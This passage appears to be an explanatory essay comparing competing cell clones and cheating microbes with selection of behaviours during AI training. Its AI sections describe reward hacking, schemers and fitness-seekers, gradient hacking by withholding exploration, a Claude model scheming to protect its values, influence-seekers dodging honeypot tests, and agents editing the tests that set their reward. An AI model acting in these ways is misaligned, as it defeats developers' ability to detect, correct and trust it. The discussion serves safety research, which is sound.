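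The paper argues by analogy from bodies to economies and from economies to AI, and it has no data on AI systems. It assumes that markets would lead AI systems to reveal what they believe. This assumption holds if traders mainly want to profit from their trades. But an AI system that wanted people to adopt a harmful policy could accept losses in the market to make the policy look good.

A common genetic interest also helps the cells in a body cooperate. A liver cell's genes, like the RAG genes at work in immune cells, reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm. People and AI systems have no shared germline, so a market would have to use prices to align them without that common interest.

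## Competing cell clones in one body compared with a single AI training run

Most clones that outgrow their neighbours never become cancers. In many older people, such clones cover much of the lining of the oesophagus, and the lining still works.

### Mutant clones in the healthy oesophagus

The clones that spread furthest in the oesophagus usually have mutations that disable *NOTCH1*, a gene for a cell-surface receptor that helps control when cells mature. Much of the evidence comes from 844 samples of healthy oesophagus from nine people aged 20 to 75. *Mutations in normal tissues* reports that the older people had more mutations and larger clones. In middle-aged and older people, cells with *NOTCH1* mutations made up between 12% and 80% of the lining, according to *Aging-associated mechanisms and metabolic vulnerabilities in esophageal carcinoma*. *Targeting notch signaling pathway in esophageal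 cancer* gives a density of about 120 different *NOTCH1* mutations per square centimetre, so these cells did not all descend from a single mutant cell.

The same *NOTCH1* mutations are less common in cancers of the oesophagus than in its normal lining. Higa and DeGregori (2019), in *Decoy fitness peaks, tumor suppression, and aging*, put them in about half of the lining's cells after age 50 but in only about 10% of the cancers. That would make a cell with a *NOTCH1* mutation about a ninth as likely as any other cell to start a cancer. Other counts found the mutations in 15% of cancers, and in 26% among 43 patients with advanced disease, which would make such a cell between a sixth and a third as likely. These ratios all exaggerate the difference if many cancers begin earlier in life, when the clones are smaller.

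Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, investigated how the clones spread and what they do to tumours. They first cut 86 samples from the oesophagus of six people aged 43 to 78 and found *NOTCH1* mutations in 81% of them. Most of these samples had probably lost both working copies of the gene. (The team deliberately sampled patches with and without the NOTCH1 protein, so 81% is not an estimate of how much of the lining was mutant.)

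The rest of the work was in mice. The lining of the oesophagus constantly renews itself as cells in the bottom layer divide. Each daughter cell either stays there to divide again or matures, moves up and falls off. Normally half of the daughters stay. Abby and colleagues deleted *Notch1* in scattered single cells and tracked their descendants. The mutant cells did not divide any faster, but more of their daughters stayed. If 52% stay instead of 50%, for instance, a clone grows by 4% per round of division and doubles in about 18 rounds. Cells without either copy of the gene also caused neighbouring normal cells to mature and leave sooner, which made room for the clone.

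After 65 weeks, clones without the NOTCH1 protein covered 12% of the lining in ordinary mice and 78% in mice that began with only one working copy of the gene in most cells of the lining. Once mutant cells had taken over the whole lining, they behaved much like normal ones. A year later, the lining had its usual thickness and cell density.

In mice given a chemical that causes tumours, *Notch1* mutations were less common in the tumours than in the healthy lining around them. Mice that lacked *Notch1* throughout the lining developed as many tumours as other mice, but smaller ones. An antibody that blocks the NOTCH1 protein also kept tumours small in mice with normal genes. Losing *Notch1* therefore helps a cell spread through healthy tissue but slows its growth if it becomes a tumour.

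Higa and DeGregori had proposed a different explanation four years earlier. They compared a *NOTCH1* mutation to a "decoy" peak in a landscape where height stands for a cell's success. A cell on a low peak has to become less successful before it can reach a higher one, so a mutant clone tends to stay where it is and occupy space that a more dangerous clone would need. Higa and DeGregori suspected that the mutation did not slow the growth of tumours whose cells carried it. The mouse results suggest that it does, because tumours grew less even where every cell in the lining lacked *Notch1* and none had an advantage over its neighbours. Competition from the clones may still add to the effect.

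How far a clone can spread depends partly on the shape of the tissue. The lining of the colon, unlike that of the oesophagus, is divided into small pits that act as barriers and confine a clone to where it began. Only about 1% of cells in the colon's lining have cancer-related mutations, according to Ng and Chan (2023), in *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape*. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, stress that a clone's fitness depends on its surroundings as well as its mutation, since inflammation or injury can turn a neutral mutation into a favourable one.

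### Clones that make sperm

A clone in the oesophagus dies with its body, however far it spreads, but a clone in the testes can pass its mutation to the next generation. Sperm come from stem cells that divide throughout a man's adult life, and some mutations cause a stem cell to leave more stem cells than its neighbours do. Its clone then produces a growing share of his sperm. A clone that grew by 15% a year, for example, would be 66 times larger after 30 years. Half of the clone's sperm would have the mutation, because its stem cells have it on only one of their two copies of the chromosome.

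The best-known examples are mutations in *FGFR2*, a gene for a receptor that responds to growth signals. A child who inherits one has Apert syndrome, in which skull bones fuse too early and fingers and toes are joined. Older fathers are more likely to have affected children because their mutant cell clones have had longer to grow.

Selection among stem cells thus favours the *FGFR2* mutation, but selection among people opposes it, since people with the syndrome have fewer children. Unlike the *t* haplotype, which has an advantage in every male with one copy of it, the mutation benefits from competition within a body only in the man in whom it arose. An affected son has the mutation in all of his stem cells, so none of them has an advantage over the others. The syndrome persists mainly because new mutations keep occurring.

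### What could compete inside a training run

The weights of a neural network (its adjustable parameters) are a poor analogue of cells. A training run usually has one current value for each weight, which is replaced at each step. Weights have no descendants, so they cannot reproduce at different rates. Gradient descent also adjusts them all to lower one shared loss, so a weight cannot gain at the expense of the rest of the network the way a *Notch1*-mutant cell does at the expense of neighboring cells.

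Behaviours under reinforcement learning are a more promising analogue of competing cell clones. A model given a programming problem might solve it as intended on some attempts and game the tests on others. Training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more frequent, and the other becomes rarer because their shares of the attempts must add up to 100%.

The simplest model of this gives each behaviour *i* an adjustable score *η*<sub>i</sub> and converts the scores into shares with a formula called the softmax:

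$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the average reward for behaviour *i*, and *r̄* the average over all attempts. The slope of *r̄* with respect to the score *η*<sub>i</sub> is *p*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*), and ordinary gradient methods change each score in proportion to this slope. A rare behaviour's score changes very little, because *p*<sub>i</sub> is small.

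A "natural" policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the shares instead of the scores. This cancels the factor *p*<sub>i</sub>, so each score changes at the rate *r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*. Under the softmax, a share's growth rate is the rate of change of its own score minus the weighted average for all the scores, which here is zero. The share therefore changes as

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

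This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. Biologists use the equation for types of organism that reproduce at different rates. It also corresponds to the covariance term in Price's equation when types pass on their traits unchanged.

Suppose an intended solution earns an average reward of 0.6, gaming the tests earns 0.9, and the model games the tests on 1% of its attempts. The equation implies that the ratio of gamed attempts to intended solutions grows at a constant rate of 0.3, the difference in reward. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so gaming the tests reaches half of all attempts after ln(99)/0.3, or about 15 units of time, and 99% after about 31. The number of training steps in a unit depends on the learning rate.

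A rare behaviour spreads much more slowly with the ordinary gradient. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the extra factor of *p*<sub>i</sub> and proposes a one-line change to the training algorithm that removes it. The table shows how long gaming the tests takes to reach half of all attempts in the same example.

| Share of attempts at the start | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
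|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 15 | 180 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 1,690 |

The two columns use different scales for a step, so the useful comparison is within each column. Making the behaviour ten times rarer adds about 8 units to the time with the natural gradient, but multiplies the time by eight or nine with the ordinary gradient. With either gradient, a behaviour that the model never tries cannot spread.

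### Evidence that behaviours compete

Real language models have no separate score for each behaviour, but some of their training follows this pattern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a version of the replicator equation to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. The equation's inputs are a behaviour's frequency before this training and its advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. A behaviour with no advantage stays at about its original frequency. The developers fitted one constant to a single run and compared the predictions with 318 runs. Using both inputs made the predictions more accurate, and the developers used them to design filters and reward changes that reduced unwanted habits such as needless formatting.

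The average reward should also rise fastest while behaviours still differ. In the replicator equation, it rises at a rate equal to the variance in reward. In the example, that variance is about 25 times greater when the model games the tests in half of its attempts than when it does so in 1%. The Beam developers' version uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, but also implies that improvement stops when no variety remains.

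Reward hacking may sometimes fail to appear because the behaviour is rare. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used graders with known biases. Models learned to exploit biases towards certain words and self-praise, but they did not hack in two other settings. The researchers suggest that the behaviour was too rare in those settings for the model to discover it in the time available, but they did not test this by making the behaviour more common.

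Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this more directly in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The team then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers.

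The model started with 40% accuracy on both A and B questions. It soon answered as Alice every time, and its accuracy rose to 63% on A questions and fell to zero on B questions. Training on B questions had the reverse effect. A larger version had 20 characters, each of which answered three of six kinds of question. Training on three kinds selected the one character that answered all three, and the model then refused the other three kinds.

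Refusal spread even though nothing in the training rewarded it, because it came with a behaviour that was rewarded, much as lethal mutations spread with the driver genes inside the *t* haplotype's inversions. But Barzdukas and colleagues built the characters on purpose and present the result as an existence proof. It shows that training can select among whole packages of behaviour when a model already contains them, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models contain such packages.

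Ordinary training appears to involve a good deal of selection. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning can work mainly by choosing among strategies from the earlier training data, sometimes with a smaller contribution from improving the strategies themselves. Reinforcement learning could also direct different problems to different strategies, so one strategy does not always take over.

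A model's behaviours also lack the boundaries that separate cells. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using a second network to score the responses. Patterns that this network scored highly spread to most of the responses and even to the models' private reasoning, which it did not score. Training that reinforces a habit in one place can produce it in another because the same weights contribute to both, whereas a *Notch1* mutation in the oesophagus does not alter cells in the liver.

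### The behavioral selection model

If behaviours compete for reward, whatever produces the winning behaviour should gain influence over the model. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) build a general account of learned goals on this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe an AI system in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the system that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence if it changes the system's actions more, or in more situations, and training selects a pattern if its influence grows. They predict that training will favour patterns that lead the system to act in ways that cause those patterns to be selected.

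They apply this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second network. Reward causes a pattern to gain influence, and the pattern with the most influence at the end of training controls what the system does once people use it. The diagram can then be used to check whether a system that pursued a given motivation would cause that motivation to be selected. They find three kinds of motivation that would do this about as well as possible.

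A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that directly causes it, such as reward. A schemer wants something that being selected would make possible. For example, a system that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run might earn high reward in training to gain the power to make them later. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, which together earn high reward in the situations that training covers.

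All three behave alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards, so selection by reward cannot determine which one develops. Mallen and Shlegeris say the outcome depends on priors, their term for everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others. Earlier training on human text is one source. A bias towards simplicity may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, while a bias towards speed may favour narrow drives, because they need less reasoning. Counting arguments favour schemers, since a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming.

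People, with their separate desires for food, sex and status, come closest to the kludge. But the scheme also includes AI systems that pursue what they were selected for, and it does not imply that selection usually produces a gap, as it did in people, between what is pursued and what was selected for.

The motivation developers intended may not be among those that get the most reward. If a faulty test sometimes passes wrong answers, a system that only wants to write correct code gets less reward than one that wants to pass tests. Mallen and Shlegeris do not think this rules out the intended motivation, because training stops well before it finds the behaviour that gets the most reward. Many current models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

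The model has acknowledged limits. Developers test a system, change the training and try again before releasing it, which selects against motivations that fail the tests but can also favour schemers that pass them deliberately. The order of events may matter too. A system that is penalised for a crude hack early on may never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded. If such accidents are common, a diagram of a typical training episode will predict little. The definition of motivation is also broad enough to describe any behaviour, so the model makes predictions only once someone has specified the priors.

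Readers also objected that the model leaves out reflection, in which a capable system thinks about its own goals and revises them, and that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. A third objection was that some of the most successful methods for shaping an AI system's character train it on written descriptions of how it should behave, which fits awkwardly with a theory about reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's framework can represent such training as another cause of selection, but it does not predict what the training will produce. When a reader asked about systems that keep learning while in use, the answer was to specify the time at which one wants to predict the system's motivations.

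The objection about reflection seems the most serious. No cell can work out which mutations would help its clone and then acquire them. An AI system might reach a new goal by reasoning, without a gradual shift in how often it showed each of its old behaviours leading up to it.

### Gradient hacking

Reflection could also change the selection itself, because a system that understood its training could affect how training changed it. This is gradient hacking by a whole model, and the replicator equation suggests one way to do it. Training can only reinforce behaviours that occur, so a system that wanted to keep its present goals could refuse to try the alternatives. It could also earn high reward for the sake of those goals, which would leave little pressure from training to change them. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that in some tests schemed to protect its values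 about animal welfare, though it rarely schemed otherwise.

In one proposal, this version of gradient hacking is compared with cancer because cancer cells also escape the controls on them. But a cancer cell can do this because earlier cells with similar mutations left more descendants, while the model would have to predict the effects of its training. The model is also the whole system in this comparison, whereas a cancer cell is one part competing with others.

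In the other version of gradient hacking, part of a network survives because training cannot easily change it. The same proposal compares this with meiotic drive. Training might not reach that part, or any change to it might raise the loss. The second case is usually successful learning, since a part whose removal makes the system worse is useful. It becomes a problem only if every small change raises the loss while some large change would lower it, so gradient descent stays in a poor local minimum. That is closer to Higa and DeGregori's decoy peak than to meiotic drive, because a driver such as the *t* haplotype disables its rivals and leaves more copies of itself, while the part of the network only stays in place.

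EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, did have parts that competed for credit. It searched for new ideas with a large collection of rules of thumb and could write new rules. Each rule had a score for its worth and earned credit for valuable discoveries. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules had discovered something.

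This rule is much more like a selfish genetic element than anything in a standard neural network. It was a separate unit with its own score, and it raised that score without improving the program's results. It could do so because EURISKO's rules had access to the records that determined their credit. Lenat solved the problem by putting some of the program's code where the rules could not change it. Gradient descent assigns credit by calculating slopes, and there is no list to which a part of the network could add its name. The closest modern risk is an agent that can edit the files or tests that determine its reward. In that case, the undeserved score goes to the agent's behaviour as a whole, so no part gains at the expense of another.

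### How closely selection and gradient descent match

Under strict assumptions, natural selection is a noisy form of gradient descent. Suppose a parent has two offspring, one with a trait 0.1 higher than its own and one with the trait 0.1 lower, and only one survives. If a higher value is slightly better, the higher offspring might survive 60% of the time. The average change in the trait is then 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.02. If fitness rose twice as steeply with the trait, the higher offspring might survive 70% of the time, and the average change would be 0.04. Over many generations, the lineage climbs at a rate proportional to the slope of fitness, although nothing calculates that slope.

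Evolution matches gradient descent in general only if genomes vary continuously and have a fixed number of dimensions, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and fitness does not depend on what other individuals are like. The simplest version of the match also requires a population of only one or two, with no mixing of genes. The match holds for larger populations if genes eventually mix throughout the population. Even then, the two processes may differ in step size, which developers control in gradient descent.

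These assumptions exclude the mechanisms by which parts of an organism subvert the whole. No gene variant in such a model can reach more than half of the offspring, copy itself to a new site in the genome or gain by harming its neighbours. The match therefore supports comparing gradient descent with selection among whole organisms, as the argument from human evolution does, but it gives no reason to expect a network to contain equivalents of meiotic drivers or cancers.

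A training run differs from a tissue partly in population size. Each square centimetre of an older oesophagus contains many clones, and a clone can grow only by displacing another. A training run may sample many attempts at every problem, but a single set of weights produces all of them. Those attempts leave no descendants and affect the next step only by contributing to one combined change in the weights.

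A cell clone passes its mutation to its descendants nearly unchanged, so its advantage can build up over decades. But a behaviour learned in training depends on weights that every later step may alter, including steps that reward something else. The behaviour's share can still grow as the replicator equation describes, but the behaviour itself may change or merge with another along the way.

Neither clonal competition nor training plans ahead but, unlike a clone, the system being trained may be able to. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up to the behavioral selection model by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one consequence. It distinguishes systems that want reward from "influence-seekers", which want to keep affecting the AI's behaviour and would give up reward to do so. Developers could expose a reward-seeker by honestly offering it high reward for misbehaving. An influence-seeker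 would refuse the offer, because accepting might lead the developers to remove it. Training against systems that accept the offer could therefore leave the influence-seekers, which are harder to detect.

Sexual species also have recombination, the swapping between chromosomes that the *t* haplotype's inversions suppress. Clones in a body lack it, so a useful mutation stays tied to the rest of its cell's genome. Gradient descent also lacks recombination, but this matters less because it estimates the effect of each weight separately. Those estimates cover only effects on the training score. The model that became Alice could have kept Bob's ability to answer B questions, but its training included no B questions, so keeping that ability would not have improved its score.

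The defences also have different histories. Selection among animals built up the controls on cell growth over an immense number of bodies, without anyone needing to understand cancer. AI developers have had only a few generations of models to learn from and must notice a problem before they can correct it, but they can then respond much faster, as Lenat did. Baldo and colleagues have partly automated the search. During training, a language model reads samples of the responses, looks for bad habits that the judge seems to reward, and writes penalties for them. This allowed training to continue for longer before quality declined. But the defence stops only habits that the language model recognises as bad, while selection among animals can act on any mutation that reduces the number of their offspring.

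## Laboratory evolution of cheating microbes and of resistance to them

Biologists have to use living species to infer how defences against cancer evolved. Microbes reproduce within hours, so researchers can watch cheating appear in a cooperating population and see whether anything stops it. They can start from a single known strain, run the same experiment in many containers at once, and freeze the ancestor to compete against its descendants later. They can also observe the populations that fail, which usually leave no trace in the wild.

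### How two soil microbes form spores

The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives alone and eats bacteria. When the bacteria run out, the amoebae release a chemical that attracts others. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes how about 10,000 amoebae then gather into a mound, which stretches into a slug a few millimetres long and crawls towards heat and light. The front 20% of the cells then die and form a stalk. The others climb it and turn into hardy spores, which disperse more easily from the top.

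The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in swarms for other microbes. When its cells starve, they exchange chemical signals and gather by the tens of thousands into a fruiting body, which holds the spores. More than 90% of the cells die, according to *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, 2022).

An amoeba cheats if its descendants make up a larger share of the spores than of the group. For example, a mutation might make its surface less sticky, so it slides to the back of the slug, where the spores form. Many *Myxococcus* cheaters in these experiments make too little of a signal that development requires. They use the signals of the cells around them and then form more than their share of the spores.

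Biologists call a cheater facultative if it cheats in mixed groups but develops normally by itself. An obligate cheater forms few or no spores without cooperators to exploit. Obligate cheaters are the greater danger to the group, because hardly any spores form once they have replaced all the other cells.

An ordinary cancer has to arise anew in each body. But a fruiting body forms from whatever cells are nearby, so a cheating microbe can travel from one group to the next as a spore and keep its advantage for many generations.

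### Cheaters that ruin their own population

In 2001 and 2002, the biologists Fiegna and Velicer mixed each of three *Myxococcus* cheaters with a cooperative strain, starting with 1% cheaters. *MyxoEE-2*, a page by Velicer's laboratory, summarises the experiment. The populations went through five cycles, each with growth in nutrient broth and then five days of starvation on agar. They were well mixed, so cheaters could exploit the cooperators for as long as any remained.

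Some cheaters coexisted with cooperators, because they did better than the cooperators when they were rare and worse when they were common. Other cheaters became so common that the population crashed. A crash could eliminate the cheater and leave some cooperators alive. But Jahan and colleagues also cite the experiment, published in 2003, as evidence that cheaters can drive an entire population extinct.

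A crash can come suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group's spore output is proportional to its share of cooperators, and that a cheater cell leaves ten times as many spores as a cooperator in the same group.

| Cycle | Cheaters when starvation begins | Spores, compared with a group without cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 91% | 9% |
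| 5 | 99% | 1% |

The group still makes more than 90% of its normal number of spores in the second cycle, but less than 10% in the fourth. Throughout, the cheater has a tenfold advantage over the cooperators in its group, so selection within the group keeps favouring it even as spore production falls, just as selection within a body favours a cancer cell even as the body dies.

### Amoebae evolved among strangers

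Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick led a larger experiment, reported in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011), to test whether *Dictyostelium* would keep cooperating if its cells rarely met close relatives. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues later sequenced the amoebae, and their paper, *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023), describes the experiment's design in detail.

The team founded 24 lines from one laboratory strain. Each round began with a million spores, which hatched, ate bacteria, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. The team then collected the new spores, mixed them thoroughly and put a million on fresh plates. Because of the mixing, a cell with a new cheating mutation nearly always had neighbours without it. The experiment ran for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations.

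By the end of the experiment, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in one line 69% could not. When the team mixed such clones with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the clones' share increased. Every line still formed some fruiting bodies when the experiment stopped, so the collapse these results suggest is an extrapolation.

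The 24 lines also helped to show why the non-fruiting clones had spread. Walker and colleagues found 38 single-letter mutations in 29 genes. Ten were in the gene *grlG*, which also had five larger changes, and the other 28 genes had one each. So many different mutations in one gene are hard to explain by chance.

But damaged copies of *grlG* might have spread for a reason unrelated to cheating. Some earlier evidence suggested that the gene encodes a receptor amoebae use to hunt bacteria, so losing it could have changed how well they fed. Walker and colleagues checked this with a parallel experiment that prevented the multicellular stage. Non-fruiting mutants increased very little in that experiment, so their advantage must come mainly from the multicellular stage, and cheating is the most likely explanation.

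Cheating does not explain everything that evolves under low relatedness, however. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) drew this conclusion from another selection experiment on the same species, in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*. A trait may spread in a mixed population simply because it helps cells grow, which is why the control without a multicellular stage is important.

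The other half of Kuzdzal-Fick's study measured how often cooperators turn into obligate cheaters by mutation. The team repeatedly restarted each of 90 lines from one amoeba picked at random. This removed nearly all competition, so even harmful mutations could accumulate. After almost a thousand generations, every line could still form fruiting bodies.

That is roughly 90,000 opportunities to lose the ability, with no losses. If the true rate were one in 30,000 per generation, the team would have expected three losses and had only a 5% chance of seeing none, so the rate is probably lower. From their own upper limit, the researchers calculated that the descendants of a single amoeba could divide for 100 generations or more before cheating became a problem.

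A hundred cell generations is more than any animal needs to reach full size. One cell becomes about 35 trillion, roughly the number in a human body, after 45 rounds of doubling, and a blue whale needs only about 11 more. But this calculation covers only growth, and large animals go on replacing cells for decades afterwards. The result also concerns mutants that gain when fruiting bodies form, whereas a cancer cell gains every time it outgrows its neighbours. It explains why the cells of a body that starts from one cell can keep cooperating while it grows, but it doesn't rule out cancer later.

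### The cheater that became a cooperator

One of Fiegna and Velicer's populations crashed when the cheater became so common that almost no spores formed. In the fourth cycle, one of the cheater's descendants acquired a mutation that restored its ability to make spores, and the population recovered. This new strain apparently replaced everything else in the population. The researchers, who had not planned to study such a recovery, described the strain in 2006 and named it Phoenix.

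Phoenix did better than both the cheater and the original cooperator at every starting frequency the team tested. It also resisted cheating by its parent strain, which could cheat the original cooperator. Comparing the genomes led the laboratory to a small RNA molecule called Pxr, part of a system that starts development according to how much food is available. Jahan and colleagues say the recovery is still not fully understood.

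The crash made the mutation advantageous, because a cell that can make spores unaided has hardly any competition when nearly every other cell depends on cooperators that are gone. But a crash also leaves few cells in which the right mutation could occur, and selection cannot produce a mutation when a population needs one, as the long wait for a suppressor in *Hypolimnas* butterflies also suggests. Phoenix shows that a cheating lineage can return to cooperation, but a single case is little evidence of how often such a mutation would arise in time to save a population.

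### Resistance to cheaters

Other experiments looked for resistance among the cooperators themselves. In *Cheater-resistance is not futile* (2009), Khare and colleagues exposed randomly mutated amoebae to a cheater with a defective *chtC* gene, which they prevented from evolving. After four rounds of development, they isolated a mutant that the cheater could not exploit. Khare and colleagues called its resistance "noble" because the mutant did not cheat its own ancestor or the original cheater.

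Hollis (2012) obtained a similar result with two established *Dictyostelium* strains, one of which strongly cheated the other. The cheater again could not evolve, but the exploited strain evolved defences within ten generations of social development.

Preventing the cheater from evolving makes resistance easier to detect, but a cheater that can evolve might find a way around that resistance. Levin and colleagues (2015) therefore studied cheaters and non-cheaters that had evolved together under low relatedness. Jahan and colleagues report that the non-cheaters had evolved resistance to the obligate cheaters before the cheaters took over, and without becoming cheaters themselves. This is better evidence about what could happen in an unmanaged population, although it covers only a short part of any arms race.

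Manhes and Velicer (2011) ran the corresponding experiment in *Myxococcus* for longer. According to *MyxoEE-5*, they founded four populations from a cooperative strain resistant to an antibiotic. In each of 20 cycles of growth and starvation, the populations developed alongside a cheater that the antibiotic could kill. The researchers killed the cheater after every cycle and added a fresh supply for the next, so only the cooperators could adapt.

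At the start, the cheater left more spores than the cooperators in a mixed group. By the end, the evolved cooperators left more than the cheater. They also suppressed other cheaters they had never encountered. When the team added the evolved cooperators to a mix of the cheater and the cooperators' ancestor, the ancestor did better than it did without them. This is policing, because the evolved cells reduced the cheater's gain and a third party benefited.

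The title of Manhes and Velicer's paper calls it "selfish" policing, and the results support that description. The evolved strains made fewer spores than before when no cheater was present, and they had become able to cheat their ancestor. They benefited their ancestor only while there was a cheater to suppress. Selection had favoured cells that left more spores when a cheater was present, and the benefit to others was a side effect, as it is with suppressors of meiotic drivers.

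The noble amoeba's resistance harms others less than the selfish bacterium's does. The experiments don't explain why, because they involve different species, cheaters and lengths of time, and a screen for resistant mutants may pick out a strain that longer competition would not favour.

### Cyanide in *Pseudomonas*

Biologists do not know how the evolved *Myxococcus* strains suppress cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a discussion of cooperation in the species, says biologists suspect a substance that inhibits the cheater. In another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, they have identified what suppresses cheaters.

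*P. aeruginosa* can live on casein, a milk protein, by releasing enzymes that digest it outside the cell. The digested food is available to every cell nearby, including those that release no enzymes. Cells make the enzymes only when there are enough cells to make it worthwhile, which they detect by quorum sensing: they release signals and respond to their concentration. Mutants without a working *lasR* gene, which encodes a receptor for one of the signals, stop making the enzymes and feed on what other cells' enzymes have digested.

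Wang and colleagues (2015) found that the cooperators also make cyanide, which they can break down with an enzyme that these cheats cannot make. This resembles the poison and antidote of the *t* haplotype in mice, except that the bacterial antidote comes with cooperation instead of with the gene variants that cheat.

The same control system governs cooperation and immunity, so a mutant that lost only its digestive enzymes, while keeping quorum sensing and the cyanide defence, should escape the policing. Jahan and colleagues discuss this general objection to defences that rely on one gene having several effects. Mutations can often separate the effects, especially when each depends on its own stretch of regulatory DNA. Their counterexample is ageing, which biologists attribute partly to gene variants that help organisms when young but harm them when old. If mutations could always separate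 such effects, selection should have removed the harmful ones long ago.

The stability of cooperation can also depend on genes with no obvious connection to cheating. The standard laboratory strain of *P. aeruginosa* has a defective copy of the gene *mexS*. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* reports that when researchers corrected this gene in the cooperators, mutants without *lasR* had a larger advantage over them, whatever the mutants' starting frequency. Experiments with only the standard strain would therefore have made cooperation look more stable than it is with a working *mexS*.

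### From agar to soil

A similar problem affects the amoebae. Cells that lack the adhesion gene *csaA* cheat their ancestor on agar, perhaps because they slip to the back of the slug, but in soil their weak adhesion keeps them from joining a group. Cells that lack another gene, *dimA*, don't respond to the signal to become stalk. They move to where the spores form, but most of them then fail to mature into spores. Both mutants avoid a sacrifice that cooperation requires, but end up worse off in at least some conditions.

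*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that a *Myxococcus* cheater's success depends on what the cells ate before they starved. It also depends on which strain the cheater meets. Laboratory tests usually pair a cheater with its parent strain, but *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that cooperators that have evolved separately can resist it. A mutant that easily outcompetes its parent in a flask may therefore find few strains it can exploit in the soil.

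Wild groups are also much less mixed than the laboratory lines. Relatedness within wild *Dictyostelium* fruiting bodies is between 0.86 and 0.97. Researchers sequenced 120 *Myxococcus* clones from six wild fruiting bodies and found that the differences within each fruiting body came from a few recent mutations rather than from unrelated cells joining the group.

Ordinary growth accounts for much of this. Dividing cells leave their offspring beside them, so a starving cell's neighbours are mostly its relatives. In the laboratory, spacing the founding spores a couple of millimetres apart is enough to produce patches of closely related amoebae. Recognition can also help, because amoebae with sufficiently different versions of two surface proteins separate as they gather. In one experiment, this kept an obligate cheater out of the fruiting body.

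Among more than 2,000 wild *Dictyostelium* clones, Kuzdzal-Fick's colleagues had found no obligate cheaters. Facultative cheating appears common when researchers mix wild clones, though some of those results may have other explanations. *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum* (2023) offers indirect evidence that conflict occurs in nature. Amoebae lost some social traits in laboratory conditions where those traits were irrelevant, which suggests that selection had maintained them in the wild.

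Researchers can change relatedness in the laboratory while holding other conditions constant, so these experiments are strong evidence about which conditions let cheaters spread. They are weak evidence about how often cheaters spread in nature, where high relatedness usually leaves them without cooperators to exploit.

### Cheats as a means of reproduction

In all the experiments described so far, researchers selected among cells and observed what happened to the group. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) also selected among groups, and gave the cheats an essential role.

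One experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a relative of the cyanide-making species. In a still tube of broth, mutants called wrinkly spreaders make a glue that holds their cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so "smooth" mutants that don't make it soon arise and multiply in the mat, which weakens and collapses. But a smooth cell could start a new mat elsewhere if one of its descendants mutated back to making glue, so the smooth cells might serve as a germline for the mat.

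Each generation in the experiment had two stages.

1. A wrinkly colony founded a mat, which had six days to grow. The line survived if the mat was still intact and had produced some smooth cells.
2. The team moved only the smooth cells to a new tube for three days. The line survived if they had produced wrinkly cells, and the commonest wrinkly type founded the next mat.

In the first attempt, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because mats had not produced smooth cells in time. The team then arranged another 120 lines in 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population replaced it. This happened about five times per generation in each population, so lines were under severe selection to complete the cycle. For comparison, the team ran a separate set of 120 lines in which only wrinkly cells passed from stage to stage.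 Both treatments lasted ten generations.

| Change from the ancestor | Smooth cells carried forward | Only wrinkly cells carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a line at leaving new mats | Rose | Rose |
| Number of cells in a mat | Fell | Rose |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less common |

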